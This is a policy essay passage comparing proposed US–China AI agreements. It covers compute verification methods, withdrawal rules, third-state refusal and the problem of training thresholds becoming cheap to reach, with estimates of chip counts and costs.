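Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, call for a US–China deal that each side would probably verify by tracking the use of computing power. They argue that export controls can only delay China's development of very powerful AI, so Washington should bargain while it is ahead. They ask nothing specific of third states, though they observe that frontier systems become easier for others to copy as the two leaders advance. A deal that slowed only the leaders would give everyone else time to catch up. The Institute estimates that the next-closest competitor would need a couple of years to do so.

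An appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes a stranger bargain among its hypothetical scenarios. (Scher also worked on the Institute's draft.) An American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and China, fearing that superintelligence will follow, threatens war. To avoid war, the United States agrees to develop AI slowly and lets China check that it does. Inspectors work mostly in the United States because about 80 percent of the world's AI chips are there. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

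Scher and Thiergart call this story plausible but not their main prediction. They set it in early 2026, and no such deal has followed. It makes sense to inspect mainly where most of the chips are, but China's smaller share would still be ample for cheating. Chinese companies owned the equivalent of about 1 million H100s at the end of 2025, ten times the 100,000 that Scher and Thiergart use as an example of a large training run. An American president could hardly defend Chinese inspections in Texas without American inspections in China. France or South Korea, meanwhile, could continue developing AI without any limit.

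### What inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart mainly examine how the two governments could verify any such promise. Inspectors would have to find the AI chips, check that nobody was using them for a forbidden training run, and confirm that safety tests used the real model and not a substitute.

The simplest method is to count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors could rule out large training runs by dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128 and allowing only slow connections between groups. The groups could still send answers to users, but they could not exchange the much larger amounts of data that training requires. Inspectors might also rerun a sample of the declared work, though they would need a data centre that both governments trusted. A tamper-proof processor attached to each chip could also monitor its work. Scher and Thiergart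 think one version of this processor might take less than two years to design and test.

Most of these methods need years of development. Until they are ready, governments could make up for weak technology by giving inspectors more access, but that increases the risk of exposing secrets.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory because secret data centres may be too hard to find. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts of power, and roughly 500 data centres worldwide already have capacities above 10 megawatts. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the processors for AI chips. Taiwan makes nearly all the leading processors, so even a deal that places no formal obligations on third states would need Taiwanese factories to report where their chips go.

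### Denying dangerous AI to criminals and terrorists

The narrowest proposal, in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, would leave every state free to develop AI. The collection contains essays by four American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue. Kyle Chan proposes that the United States and China adopt common safeguards against cyber, chemical and biological misuse, share information about attackers and set up an emergency channel. Zheng Lefeng states that the aim is not to constrain each other's AI development. The incident channel that Trump and Xi approved in September 2026 partly matches the emergency channel Chan proposes.

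Third states still matter because attackers can use whichever system has the weakest safeguards. Zheng therefore considers cooperation between the two countries necessary but far from sufficient, and wants to extend it through the UN. Qi Haotian warns against restrictions that widen the technology gap and would rather help developing countries strengthen their own oversight. Michael O'Hanlon doubts that such measures will be enough while the major powers prepare to use advanced technology against each other.

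Common safeguards work best on models that companies run on their own servers, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove them. A serious effort would probably also need a joint ban on publishing the most capable models. Developers in the UAE and elsewhere who build on free Chinese models would then lose access to the most capable new ones, although nobody had asked their governments to abstain.

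### If one holder leaves

The Institute's draft requires a state that wants to leave to give a year's notice, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year the state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking machines, and members may still attack its facilities later if it pursues superintelligence. A small country might submit to this, but the United States or China almost certainly would not, and forcing either to comply could lead to nuclear war.

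The Institute mentions stronger safeguards. Each holder could install a switch in the other's data centres that would shut them down permanently, or chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. These would give each holder more to lose by leaving, but would also let each cripple the other's economy during a crisis over Taiwan. Putting the main data centres in third countries would give the host governments some of that power instead.

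NPT+ could survive a departure for a while. If China left, the United States and its partners could keep restricting most advanced chips, but Chinese companies could supply models and, in time, chips to states that had promised to abstain. Under the one-sided deal, an American departure would bring back the threat of war. A departure would damage joint denial the least, because both countries would still want to keep terrorists from misusing their models even if they stopped sharing information.

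### If a capable third state refuses

A third state's refusal to join does more damage to a halt than to the privilege version of an agreement. If the United States and China stop, a third state that continues will eventually overtake them. If they keep advancing, that state may remain behind, and they can tolerate its absence as they tolerated nuclear-armed France outside the NPT. Third states have more reason to accept a halt, because it also binds the United States and China, but a halt depends more on every third state accepting.

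Refusing to sell new chips would not stop a state that already had enough. By the Institute's figures, 10,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in little more than a day, so they could carry out a run 100 times as large in about four months. Nvidia has agreed to supply South Korea with 260,000 chips. The coalition would have to persuade a state with enough chips to put them under monitoring before sanctions had much effect, or consider sabotage.

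An international monopoly might discourage newcomers by staying so far ahead that they saw no point in competing. That would deter a state seeking profit or prestige, but not one that wanted only enough AI to defend itself without foreign help. Joint denial would suffer most if a state refused to join and let its companies publish dangerous models, because everyone else's safeguards would then protect much less.

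### When the threshold becomes cheap to reach

The Institute cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ calculations would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week without telling the authorities. To keep the same level of control, the agreement would have to reduce the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to the equivalent of about a sixth of one, which a powerful home computer can match. The Institute doubts that governments could monitor consumer machines and thinks it would be wrong to try.

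The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. If the restrictions slowed the improvement to, say, a factor of 1.3 a year, the same fall would take more than 17 years. But a few people with ordinary computers might make an important discovery in secret, and a single invention can equal years of steady progress. The Institute cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

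Cheating is already possible with far less than a giant data centre. One hundred H100s, worth about $3 million at the Institute's price, could reach the 10²⁴ limit in 117 days, and according to the draft, clusters smaller than that may be quite difficult to find. A state could also split a run that needs 100,000 chips among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart note that a government could easily afford this even if it cost 30 percent more.

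The technical staff could lower the draft's thresholds immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days both holders would have to approve the change. Each reduction would subject more universities and small companies in third states to inspection. Governments that had joined believing the rules covered only giant data centres might then refuse to continue participating.

Cheaper training would also undermine the designs that leave the holders free to advance. The holders could stay ahead, but their lead would not protect them if a model several years old could help someone make a biological weapon. Joint denial would become much harder once criminals could train such models themselves. A monopoly on chips would be of little use if ordinary computers could do the same work.
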